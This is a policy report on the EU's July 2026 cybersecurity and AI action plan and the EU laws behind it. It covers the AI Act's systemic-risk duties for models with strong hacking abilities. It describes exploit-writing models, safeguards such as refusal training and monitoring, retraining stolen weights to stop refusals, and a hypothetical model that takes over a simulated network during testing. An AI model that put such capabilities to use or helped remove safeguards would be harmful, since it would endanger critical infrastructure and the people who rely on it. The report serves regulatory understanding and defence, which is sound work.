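# How the July 2026 EU action plan on cybersecurity and AI fits existing EU law

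## The action plan and the laws behind it

The Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence is a policy document that the European Commission, the EU's executive, presented in Strasbourg on 7 July 2026. It concerns the most advanced AI models, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the best human specialists and so can help both attackers and defenders. The plan proposes no legislation and instead coordinates instruments the EU already has, through nine "key actions" that build on five existing laws. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters that the focus would be on enforcing existing rules, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) describes the plan as "mostly recommendations"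 in its summary line.

The Commission does not name any AI company in the plan, but the events of the preceding three months explain most of it. On 7 April the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explained that the company would not release the model generally but would give access to eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The Commission also asked for access. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that talks with Anthropic had not secured it by early May, while OpenAI was offering the Commission one of its own models. Commission officials planned a trip to San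 Francisco in late May to press the request, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Then, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching both off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A Commission spokesperson replied that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). The US lifted the controls on 30 June (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026), one week before the Commission presented its plan.

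### Three pillars and nine key actions

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has three parts, which the Commission calls pillars.

Pillar 1 deals with AI models. The Commission wants Europeans to learn early what a new model could do in a cyberattack, get access to it on clear terms, and test it safely before using it on a power grid or hospital network. Each aim has its own key action. An EU-based evaluation capacity would assess the risks of AI models and the safeguards on them. The Blueprint would advise providers, the companies that develop the models, on how to give European organisations access. A testing platform would let those organisations see how well AI performs in cyber defence, partly on simulated copies of real systems.

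Pillar 2 concerns the organisations that attackers would target. AI shortens the time an attacker needs to exploit a flaw, so defenders have to repair their systems faster too. The Commission considers installing fixes a greater challenge than finding flaws and publishing the fixes. Its key actions are practical guidance from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, an overhaul of how Europe handles vulnerability reports, and a campaign to support open source software, whose code anyone may inspect and reuse. In the campaign, volunteers from government and industry would sponsor open source projects by lending skilled staff or AI tools to the projects' maintainers.

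Pillar 3 is industrial policy. The Commission will hold a competition, the Grand Challenge, for AI that helps security teams repair vulnerabilities. It also wants to open the computing power of the AI Factories, a network of EU-backed supercomputing sites, to cyber defence, and to train security staff to use AI. The Commission counts €200 million for AI and cybersecurity from two EU funding programmes by the end of the current EU budget, plus €100 million for start-ups in strategic defence technology, including cyber and AI firms. These sums are modest compared with the cost of building Europe's own frontier AI, the most advanced kind. In the same document, the Commission puts that cost at hundreds of billions of euros, most of which would have to come from private investors. The key actions under this pillar will help European firms build security tools on top of existing models, but are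 unlikely to produce a European rival to Mythos.

The table gives the nine key actions with the dates in the communication.

| No. | Key action | Who acts | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Support the establishment of an EU evaluation capacity for AI models, which must include cybersecurity | Commission | 2027 |
| 2 | Define the Blueprint for structured access to advanced AI capabilities for cybersecurity | Commission, in coordination with ENISA | Q4 2026 |
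| 3 | Develop a secure testing platform for AI in cybersecurity | ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service | Q4 2026 |
| 4 | Issue guidance and advisories on AI-powered threats and on the secure use of AI in cybersecurity operations | ENISA, with other EU bodies | From Q3 2026 |
| 5 | Make vulnerability management practices and tools fit for the age of AI | Commission, Member States, ENISA and industry | From Q3 2026 |
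| 6 | Launch a first pilot of the Critical Open Source Resilience Campaign | ENISA, with the Commission, Member States, open source communities, other EU bodies and industry | Q4 2026 |
| 7 | Launch the Grand Challenge on AI-powered cybersecurity | Commission, with the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre (which supports cyber research and industry) and ENISA | Q4 2026 |
| 8 | Aim to make AI Factories' computing capacity available for cyber resilience | Commission, jointly with Member States | None |
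| 9 | Develop training modules on AI for cybersecurity professionals | Commission, with Member States and industry | Q4 2026 |

Some of these dates are weaker commitments than they seem. Key Actions 4 and 5 have a starting date but no deadline. Key Action 8 has no date, and the Commission only "will aim" to carry it out. The European Commission's press release of the same day, *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes the evaluation capacity as "expected to be operational in 2027". In the communication, the Commission says only that it will "support the establishment" of the capacity, with 2027 in brackets, and that could happen well before the capacity evaluates anything.

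The Commission also made promises outside the nine key actions. It will propose criteria for the outside experts who evaluate AI models, explore whether EU countries could buy access to frontier models jointly, and set up a working group on the security risks of frontier AI in defence. A closing chapter covers cooperation with the G7, NATO and other partners. None of these commitments has a deadline.

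### Regulations, directives and communications

Understanding the plan requires distinguishing three kinds of EU document. A regulation is a law that applies directly in all 27 Member States, without national parliaments having to act first, and a company that breaches it can face a penalty. A directive requires Member States to achieve a result and leaves them to write the rules into national law by a deadline, a step called transposition. Until a country has done so, authorities there generally cannot enforce the directive against companies. A communication, such as the action plan, sets out what the Commission thinks and intends, and is not binding on companies or Member States.

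Four of the five laws behind the plan are regulations: the AI Act, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) and the Cyber Solidarity Act. The fifth, NIS2, is a directive, so its effect still varies from country to country.

An EU law also has more than one starting date. It becomes part of EU law when it enters into force, shortly after publication, but its duties often apply only months or years later, to give companies time to prepare. News reports regularly confuse the two dates, which are three years apart for the CRA.

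Finally, the Commission relies at several points in the plan on its own proposals for EU laws. These bind nobody until the European Parliament and the Council, where the Member States' ministers sit, adopt them. Even the plan's definition of frontier AI comes from a draft law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission had only recently proposed.

The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, backed by the Commission's powers to demand information and impose fines. ENISA is a separate agency, founded in 2005. It has had a permanent mandate since the EU adopted the Cybersecurity Act in 2019, which is a different law from the Cyber Solidarity Act. ENISA advises, coordinates and runs shared services, but it cannot fine companies. Six of the nine key actions name ENISA. None names the AI Office, although the Commission expects the new evaluation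 capacity to support that office's work.

### The five laws

The Commission proposes no new laws because it considers that these five already form a framework "robust to technological and threat developments". It adds the condition "if implemented effectively", and in July 2026 much of the implementation was still to come. Enforcement of the AI Act's rules for the most capable models had not begun, most of the CRA did not yet apply, and some Member States still had no national NIS2 law.

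**The AI Act** binds companies and public bodies that develop AI or use it in their work, with stricter requirements where the risk is higher. Its rules on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and go into many products, matter most for the plan. Providers must document these models. If a model is capable or widely used enough to be classed as having systemic risk, its provider must also assess and reduce its risks, including misuse for cyberattacks. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, began on 2 August 2026. National authorities supervise most other uses of AI.

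The Act changed within weeks of the plan. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) noted. It moved the duties for a long list of "high-risk" AI systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). AI used in critical infrastructure is on that list, and in the plan the Commission had cited those very duties as a source of cybersecurity requirements. That part of the foundation will therefore not be in place until the end of 2027. The amendment strengthened the AI Office, however. The office is now the sole supervisor of AI systems built on a general-purpose model when companies in the same group developed both, as FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes. (FPF is the Future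 of Privacy Forum, a think tank.)

**NIS2**, the directive on network and information security, covers organisations in 18 critical sectors. Eleven of these count as highly critical, including energy, transport, health, drinking water and public administration; the other seven include postal services and food production. These organisations must manage the risks to their networks and systems, limit the damage from incidents, and report significant ones. National authorities enforce these duties. Member States had to transpose the directive into national law by October 2024, according to the European Commission's *EU cybersecurity policies*. Only 21 of the 27 had done so by May 2026, according to a European Cyber Security Organisation count cited by LaCasse. In the plan, the Commission calls for transposition "as a matter of urgency", 21 months after the deadline. It has also proposed amendments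 to the directive, in a package of 20 January 2026 that includes a revision of the Cybersecurity Act.

**DORA** sets cybersecurity rules for finance, much as NIS2 does for the other critical sectors. Banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies must control the risks in their computer systems, test those systems, report major incidents and monitor the technology suppliers they depend on. It has applied since 17 January 2025. Financial supervisors enforce it, and the EU's supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets oversee the technology suppliers that matter most to the sector. Because DORA is a regulation, banks have had the same duties under it across the EU, even in countries that are late in implementing NIS2.

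**The CRA** applies to products, whereas NIS2 and DORA apply to organisations. Makers of software and of hardware that connects to other devices or networks must design security in and keep handling vulnerabilities after the sale. Importers and distributors have lighter duties. The CRA entered into force on 10 December 2024. Some provisions apply earlier, but the main requirements apply from 11 December 2027, about twenty months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. National market surveillance authorities will enforce the law and can have unsafe products taken off the market. The Commission's biggest worry is a flood of newly discovered flaws, and the CRA makes manufacturers responsible for providing fixes.

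**The Cyber Solidarity Act**, in force since February 2025, differs from the other four laws because it mostly creates shared services and places few duties on companies, so there is little to enforce. It set up a network of centres that detect threats across borders, a procedure for reviewing major incidents, and the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of trusted private firms under EU contract to help when a large attack hits. Countries can request help from the Reserve, and if no emergency comes, they can convert the response services the EU has already paid for into preventive work. In the plan, the European Commission encourages them to do this through vulnerability scanning, automated penetration testing (simulated attacks that look for a way in) and advice on what to patch.

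## Whether the plan makes new rules

The action plan makes no new rules. According to The Record, Virkkunen told reporters that no legislation would accompany it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law (2026), an American policy group, also found no new compliance obligations in it. The European Commission's most explicit statement on this is that the Blueprint, its planned guidance on access to restricted models, "will not introduce new obligations for providers".

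The plan is not binding because it is a Commission communication. Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists the legal acts that EU institutions can adopt: regulations, directives and decisions, which are binding, and recommendations and opinions, which are not. Communications are not on the list. The Commission can publish one at any time, without a vote in Parliament or among the Member States. It sent the action plan to Parliament and the Council, and the Council circulated it to national delegations on 9 July, but neither institution had anything to adopt. Authorities cannot fine a company for ignoring the plan, and courts cannot order a Member State to follow it.

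The Commission's verbs can mislead about what is compulsory, so readers have to check the underlying law. The plan says Member States "must consider the risks from advanced AI in their supervisory work", which sounds like a legal command, although the plan cannot issue one. It also says Member States "should" update their policies on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the procedure by which researchers report a flaw privately so that the maker can fix it before the public learns of it. Yet it describes that update as part of their obligations under NIS2.

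### Four kinds of action

The plan's actions fall into four kinds: using existing powers, issuing guidance, urging Member States to do what the law already requires, and spending money.

Enforcement of the AI Act is the plan's clearest use of an existing power. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from the providers of the most capable models, evaluate those models itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. The AI Act set that date in 2024, so these powers did not depend on the July plan.

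Under Key Action 4, ENISA is to issue non-binding advice on AI-powered threats. As an example of such advice, the Commission cites an April 2026 blog post in which CERT-EU, the cybersecurity team of the EU's institutions, urged defenders to adapt to AI that finds vulnerabilities. This kind of advice can be useful and quick to produce.

In the plan, the Commission calls on Member States to transpose NIS2, an existing legal duty that is long overdue. It could go further by bringing infringement proceedings against late countries, which can lead to financial penalties from the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission does not mention such proceedings in the plan.

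Spending covers most of the third pillar, and also the staff and equipment for shared services such as the testing platform.

The nine key actions consist of guidance, shared services, voluntary cooperation and funding, and none of them uses regulatory power. The passages on AI Act enforcement and NIS2 are backed by binding law, but they are not part of the key actions. In them, the Commission mostly restates what was going to happen anyway or should already have happened.

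### The money in the third pillar

Funding is the easiest way for the Commission to change something without a new law, because the EU has already adopted the programmes and their budgets. Horizon Europe pays for research, and Digital Europe pays for putting technology to use. Applying for a grant is voluntary, but a company or university that wins one signs an agreement with binding conditions.

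Little of this money is new. The European Commission describes the €200 million from the two programmes as part of investments "already being made". It gives the example of three large Horizon Europe projects, due to start at the end of 2026. They will develop AI that monitors systems, detects attacks and repairs the damage, and generative AI tools that check compliance and fix flaws automatically.

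The €100 million is even less specific to cybersecurity and AI. The EIC Fund, through which the European Innovation Council buys stakes in young technology companies, is to invest this sum in strategic defence technology by the end of 2026. Cyber and AI firms will get an unspecified part of it. The Record compared the two amounts with the roughly $125 billion that Meta alone was expected to invest in 2026. Together they come to about $342 million, or one day of that spending.

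The Grand Challenge is the newest item. According to the Commission, AI is improving faster at finding vulnerabilities than at fixing them, which favours attackers. Entries should therefore help with the whole repair process, and promising ones will be tested in realistic conditions. A public letter had called for such a European competition. The Commission does not specify a budget or prize, so the competition's scale is hard to judge.

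Two other key actions extend existing schemes. AI Factories already offer small firms and start-ups in the EU free computing time, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law notes. The Commission wants to make that capacity available for testing, training and running AI models for cyber defence. The new training modules will come under the Cybersecurity Skills Academy, which relies on voluntary pledges from companies, training providers and universities.

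For Europe's own frontier models, the Commission mainly lists earlier decisions, such as its award of supercomputer time to the EUROPA consortium, which is to build an open source model covering all 24 official EU languages. The larger sums depend on funding instruments that did not exist in July. The Commission was still consulting Member States and the European Investment Bank on a new vehicle for buying stakes in technology companies. It also promises support through the European Competitiveness Fund, whose founding regulation was only a proposal in June 2026.

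### How non-binding guidance gains legal weight

Companies cannot safely ignore any guidance that comes out of the plan, because EU laws often state duties in open terms that someone has to interpret. NIS2, for instance, requires organisations to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures against cyber risks. Suppose ENISA advises energy companies to install critical fixes within days because attackers now use AI, and one company takes two months and suffers a serious attack. The national authority cannot punish the company for disregarding ENISA, but it can find that two months was not appropriate under NIS2 and cite ENISA's advice as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

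The Court of Justice has recognised that non-binding documents can have legal effects. In *Grimaldi*, a 1989 case about occupational diseases, it held that national courts must consider EU recommendations, particularly where these help to interpret national law or supplement binding EU rules. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, a 2005 case about cartel fines, it held that the Commission may not depart from its own published guidelines in an individual case without reasons compatible with equal treatment. A court could make little use of the action plan itself, since it mostly announces future work. The documents that follow from it could matter more, especially if the Commission uses them to explain how it will exercise its own powers.

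The AI Act goes further by giving voluntary codes of practice a formal role. Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages and helps industry and other experts to draw up these codes. Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk may rely on a code to show that it meets its duties, until a harmonised European standard is available. Signing a code is optional, but a provider that doesn't sign still has the same duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

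Two of the plan's promises connect to this mechanism. In one, the Commission says it will propose criteria for outside evaluators "for the purpose of the Code of Practice", which already asks providers to use adequately qualified external evaluators. The criteria will shape what "adequately qualified" means, and so which evaluations the AI Office is likely to accept. Proposing them may be the most consequential rule-making in the plan, although it is not among the nine key actions.

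The other connection is the Blueprint. The Commission wants it to identify safety measures that complement what providers do about systemic risk, and refers to Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to assess and mitigate such risks. The Code of Practice mentions releasing a model in stages as one possible safety measure. A provider that staged its release as the Blueprint recommends could cite the Blueprint if the AI Office asked how it was limiting misuse. The link to Article 55(1)(b) is of little use against a provider that gives Europeans no access, because withholding a model also limits misuse. Article 55(1)(b) can give the Blueprint more weight as a standard for safe access, but does not turn it into a right to access.

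### A definition from a law not yet adopted

In the plan, the Commission also relies on its proposal for a Cloud and AI Development Act, COM(2026) 502, published five weeks earlier on 3 June 2026. The proposed regulation would speed up data centre construction, set four levels of assurance for cloud services that public bodies buy, and support European AI projects. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, some of these would be "Frontier AI Priority Projects", which could receive dedicated support. The Commission counts on the proposal to direct EU computing resources to such projects.

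The plan also takes its definition of frontier AI from Article 2(4) of the proposal, which covers versatile AI models, and systems built on them, whose performance is close to, at or beyond the current state of the art. The AI Act has no such category. Its extra duties apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning a risk that comes with especially powerful capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

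Many models will fit both descriptions, including those that are best at finding software flaws. But the categories can come apart:

- **An ageing model.** The proposal's test is relative, so a leading model stops being frontier AI once newer ones have left it far behind. It may still be capable and widely used enough to carry systemic risk under the AI Act.
- **A promising newcomer.** A European project that comes close to the state of the art could count as frontier AI, and qualify for support, before its model meets the AI Act's test.
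- **A product built on a model.** A security tool that runs on a frontier model can itself be frontier AI under the proposal. The AI Act's systemic-risk duties fall on the provider of the underlying model.

The definitions differ because the proposal's is for deciding which projects deserve help, while the AI Act's is for deciding which providers need closer supervision. Calling a model "frontier" in the action plan therefore has no legal consequence. The AI Office can enforce the systemic-risk duties against a provider only if the provider's model falls into the AI Act's own category.

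The Commission is also inconsistent in its terms within the plan. The opening paragraph describes frontier models as "the most advanced AI models available or under development", which would exclude a model that merely approaches the state of the art. The Blueprint is to deal with "AI with advanced cyber capabilities", a phrase the Commission does not define. The Blueprint will have to specify which models it covers, since a provider cannot follow guidance without knowing whether it applies.

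The Cloud and AI Development Act was still a proposal when the European Parliamentary Research Service last updated its briefing, *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), on 18 November 2026. The Commission took public comments until 9 September. MEPs presented a report on the proposal in November, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). Parliament and the Council have an equal say in the decision, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

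Agreement may take some time because the proposal is contentious. The European Parliamentary Research Service found that several European organisations support it, while others, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory and fear for their access to the European cloud market. Connect Europe (2026), an industry body for telecoms operators, welcomes the proposal but wants faster permits for digital infrastructure everywhere, not only in designated data centre zones. Warso and Irion (2026) argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that its rules on public purchasing are more likely to preserve Europe's dependence on a few foreign cloud companies than to end it. These disputes are about cloud services and data centres more than frontier AI, but Parliament and the Council can amend any article. If they change the definition, the term in the action plan will no longer match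 the law it came from.

### Criticism of the plan

Much of the early criticism was that the Commission had little to offer. Euronews called the plan a patchwork of existing regulatory tools and new initiatives, and reported that unnamed critics saw it as a typical EU reflex to produce paperwork. Le Monde Informatique, a French trade publication, called the plan "timid" in its headline (*Le timide plan de l'UE face aux modèles IA spécialisés en cybersécurité*) and said it amounts to intentions, with no power to constrain AI models that are mostly American.

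"Patchwork" is a fair description of the plan, which the Commission itself presents as building on existing law. The complaint about American models is partly right, because the plan creates no power over them. But the AI Act applies to every provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and the Commission can ultimately have a model withdrawn. The Commission cannot make an American company offer a model to Europeans, or stop the US government from forbidding the company to do so, as happened in June.

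The European Parliament debated the plan on the day it was presented. The Finnish MEP Aura Salla argued that Europe's dependency "is not primarily about AI models" but about the infrastructure they run on. If Salla is right, the Cloud and AI Development Act will matter more than anything in the action plan. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch MEP who steered NIS2 through Parliament, warned companies that hackers with the latest AI models would test their systems and try to put them out of business. That warning fits the Commission's emphasis on carrying out existing duties.

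Industry groups worried less about the plan being weak than about its side effects. techUK, a British trade body, noted in *EU Commission publishes Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the plan's emphasis on European sovereignty could sideline non-EU companies, though it was encouraged by the chapter on international partners. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law feared that AI companies might face several inconsistent procedures for access and evaluation if the EU's arrangements diverged from those of the United States and other partners. Even if the procedures were voluntary, these differences could slow the release of tools to defenders.

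The Commission responds to the charge that the plan is weak by saying that the existing laws are sound and need to be implemented first. The time it takes to make a new law partly supports this. The Commission proposed the CRA in September 2022, more than five years before its main duties apply. A new law proposed in July 2026 on the same timetable would take effect in late 2031. The EU can move faster, as it did with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took about eight months from proposal to entry into force. But the Omnibus only amended an existing law, and it postponed the high-risk duties, which weakens the Commission's argument that the framework is already in place.

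The case for relying on existing law is strongest for the second pillar. Organisations that manage their risks, install fixes quickly and buy securely designed products will be harder to attack, whether or not the attacker uses AI. NIS2, DORA and the CRA already require much of this. The case is weaker for access to models, because none of the five laws gives European defenders a right to use a model that its provider has restricted. European authorities and ENISA obtained limited access to Mythos, but Euronews attributed that to intense lobbying by Brussels.

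## What the AI Act requires of the most capable models

The first pillar of the plan depends on Chapter V of the AI Act, which sets the rules for general-purpose AI models. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risk". That category is broad enough to include cyberattacks, although none of the chapter's articles mentions models that help hackers.

### When a model has systemic risk

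Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale across the value chain, for example from a model to the products that other companies build on it.

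A general-purpose model that can break into common operating systems fits this definition well, because few models can do this and a single flaw can expose millions of computers. Recital 110 of the Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, lists offensive cyber capabilities among the risks that need attention, including help with discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. Recitals create no duties, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles.

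The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the text as amended in July 2026, places a model in the category if technical tools such as benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities. Because the results of such tests can be disputed, the Act also presumes that a model has these capabilities if it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train, unless its provider can show otherwise. A cluster of 10,000 AI chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would pass that number in about 29 days.

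Training compute is a poor measure of hacking skill, though it is easy to count. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* compares two Anthropic models that are both very likely above the threshold. Claude Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser 181 times in several hundred attempts, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice. The threshold puts both models in the same category, so this difference can only be identified in the later steps of the process.

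A dangerous model may also fall below the threshold, for instance because its developer found a way to train it with less computation. The Commission can then designate the model as having systemic risk, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. But Chapter V covers only general-purpose models, so it does not apply to a model that can find software flaws and do little else, however good it is at finding them.

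Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. Developers plan the size of a large training run in advance, so the two weeks can begin long before the model is finished.

When notifying the Commission, the provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument, which would be hard to make for a model with strong hacking skills. If a provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model anyway. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

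### What every general-purpose provider owes

Providers of all general-purpose models have basic duties under the European Commission's *Article 53*. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' abilities and limits. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, as Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) notes. This last requirement applies to every American developer whose models the plan concerns.

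Open source models are exempt from both documentation duties unless they have systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies that modify a model become providers only in exceptional cases, so a European security firm that adapts someone else's model will usually have no provider duties.

According to the law firm WSGR, providers of models that reached the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the July amendments to the Act did not change this timetable. The models that prompted the action plan all came out in 2026, so their providers get no extra time.

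### The four duties of Article 55

*Article 55* adds four duties for the providers of models with systemic risk.

The provider must evaluate the model using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model cause harm or get past its safeguards, and the provider must document the results. The European Commission's *Recital 114* says the evaluations should take place particularly before the model first goes on the market. It also says the duties apply whether the model is sold separately or inside a product, so a company cannot avoid them by offering its model only as part of a security tool.

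Article 55(1)(b) requires the provider to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources. The plan relies on this duty more than on any other. The risks may come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it. Because use is included, the provider has to consider what its customers could do with the model, including customers who lie about their intentions. Recital 110 lists factors that affect the risk, including the model's access to tools, how the provider releases it and how easily someone could remove its guardrails.

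The provider must track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The reports should cover possible corrective measures.

Finally, Article 55 requires the provider to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but it gives no test for what level is "adequate". Recital 115 of the Act mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, theft and attempts to get around safety measures. It suggests securing the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training that determine how it behaves), algorithms, servers and data sets. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity, including those in Article 55.

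### Attacks on the model and attacks with the model

The Act's duty to mitigate systemic risk covers the main danger in the action plan, which is that someone uses a model to attack a hospital or a power grid. The separate duty to provide cybersecurity covers attacks on the provider, such as attempts to steal or sabotage the model.

A provider might keep its model's weights on well-guarded servers but sell any customer access to a model that writes exploits on request. Another might train its model to refuse such requests but leave the weights where an intruder can copy them.

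Poor security can also undo the safeguards against misuse. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on their own computers, where the provider cannot monitor requests or close accounts, and can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. A provider therefore has to protect a model more strongly if its misuse could do more harm.

*Risk without borders*, an analysis from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, found that the Act covers the malicious use of AI unevenly. Chapter V places its duties on providers, so it affects criminals only through what providers do to stop them. It also imposes the heavier duties only for models with systemic risk, although attackers can do damage with less capable ones.

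### How the Code of Practice deals with hacking

Article 55 does not specify how to evaluate a model that can hack or what would make it safe enough to sell. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) fills in much of this with ten commitments. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET) described the chapter as the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models. The Commission and the AI Board, where the Member States are represented, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for showing compliance, but following it does not conclusively prove that a provider has met its duties.

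As of September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one that deals with hacking. Many of the other signatories are smaller firms, and the chapter concerns only the few providers of models with systemic risk.

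*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) points out that Meta is the most prominent company not to have signed. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have not signed either. Non-signatories can expect more requests for information and will have to explain their methods in more detail.

Cyber offence is one of four systemic risks that signatories to the Code must always examine, in addition to looking for systemic risks in general. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must examine cyber offence even if they built their model for something else, such as office work. The Code defines it as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure. A model can contribute by making attacks much easier for people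 with little skill or by making skilled attackers much more effective, for example by automating the discovery of vulnerabilities or by writing exploits.

**Risk tiers.** For each of the four risks, the signatory defines tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level, so that the company considers that level before the model reaches it. OpenAI was already using such a scheme when it classed GPT-5.3-Codex as having "High" cybersecurity capability, a case CERT-EU mentions. The signatory then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case tests underestimated the model or safeguards fail. If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk.

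The Code lets each signatory define its own tiers, which it must justify to the AI Office. One company might treat a model's ability to break into a small office network as a serious warning, while another might do so only if the model can attack well-defended targets. This flexibility lets the Code keep up with the technology, but two signatories can reach different decisions about equally dangerous models.

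**Mitigations.** The signatory chooses safeguards that suit the model and its release strategy. The Code's examples include filtering the training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and initially limiting access to vetted users. The safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them.

This is hard to do for hacking, because a security team looking for holes in its own network asks many of the same questions as an intruder. A model that refuses all of these questions is safer but of little use to defenders. The Code recognises the general problem and encourages signatories to develop targeted methods that reduce a risk while keeping the model's beneficial abilities. Its example comes from biology, where the same knowledge can be used for medicine and weapons.

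**Security of the model.** Signatories state which attackers their defences should keep out. These must include hostile insiders, as well as outsiders comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The Code of Practice does not name foreign intelligence services, only "other expected threat actors", but the developer of a model with exceptional hacking skills would have good reason to expect attacks from them. The required measures include a register of every copy of the weights, encryption, and tight limits on who can access them.

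These security commitments lapse once a company makes the weights available for anyone to download, since theft is no longer a concern. They also do not apply to a model that is less capable than one already available for download. In the plan, the European Commission expects open source models to keep catching up with the leading models. If they do, more closed models will become exempt. A provider that publishes the weights must still mitigate misuse, but this is harder because it can no longer monitor users or withdraw access.

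The signatory sets out all of this for the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report. The report must describe the model, explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. It must also give the results of the relevant evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so that the AI Office can judge for itself what the model did. Signatories may also have to publish a summary, leaving out anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal commercial secrets.

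The AI Office receives the report without redactions unless national security law requires them. If the US government classified test results showing how well a model can attack computer systems, an American company could use this exception to withhold the evidence the AI Office most needs.

### One model from training to its first incident

Suppose an American company that has signed the Code plans a general-purpose model called Kestrel. On 1 February 2027 it decides on a training run that will exceed 10^25 operations. It now knows that Kestrel will cross the threshold, so it must notify the Commission by 15 February. If this is its first such model, it also needs a written framework for managing systemic risks that sets out risk tiers and the safeguards for each. It must complete the framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release.

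Testing starts in April. According to the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Testers have to match the skill of the attackers they worry about, so they give Kestrel hacking tools and plenty of computing time. Kestrel then takes over a simulated corporate network without help. Under the company's framework, this result puts the model in a tier where the risk is acceptable only with strong safeguards, which it does not yet have.

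The company trains Kestrel to refuse requests for attacks, adds a system that monitors conversations for signs of hacking, and gives only vetted security teams access to the model's full abilities. It then reassesses the risks, with both its own testers and outside evaluators trying to defeat the safeguards. The company fixes the weaknesses they find, concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable, and releases Kestrel in the EU on 1 June.

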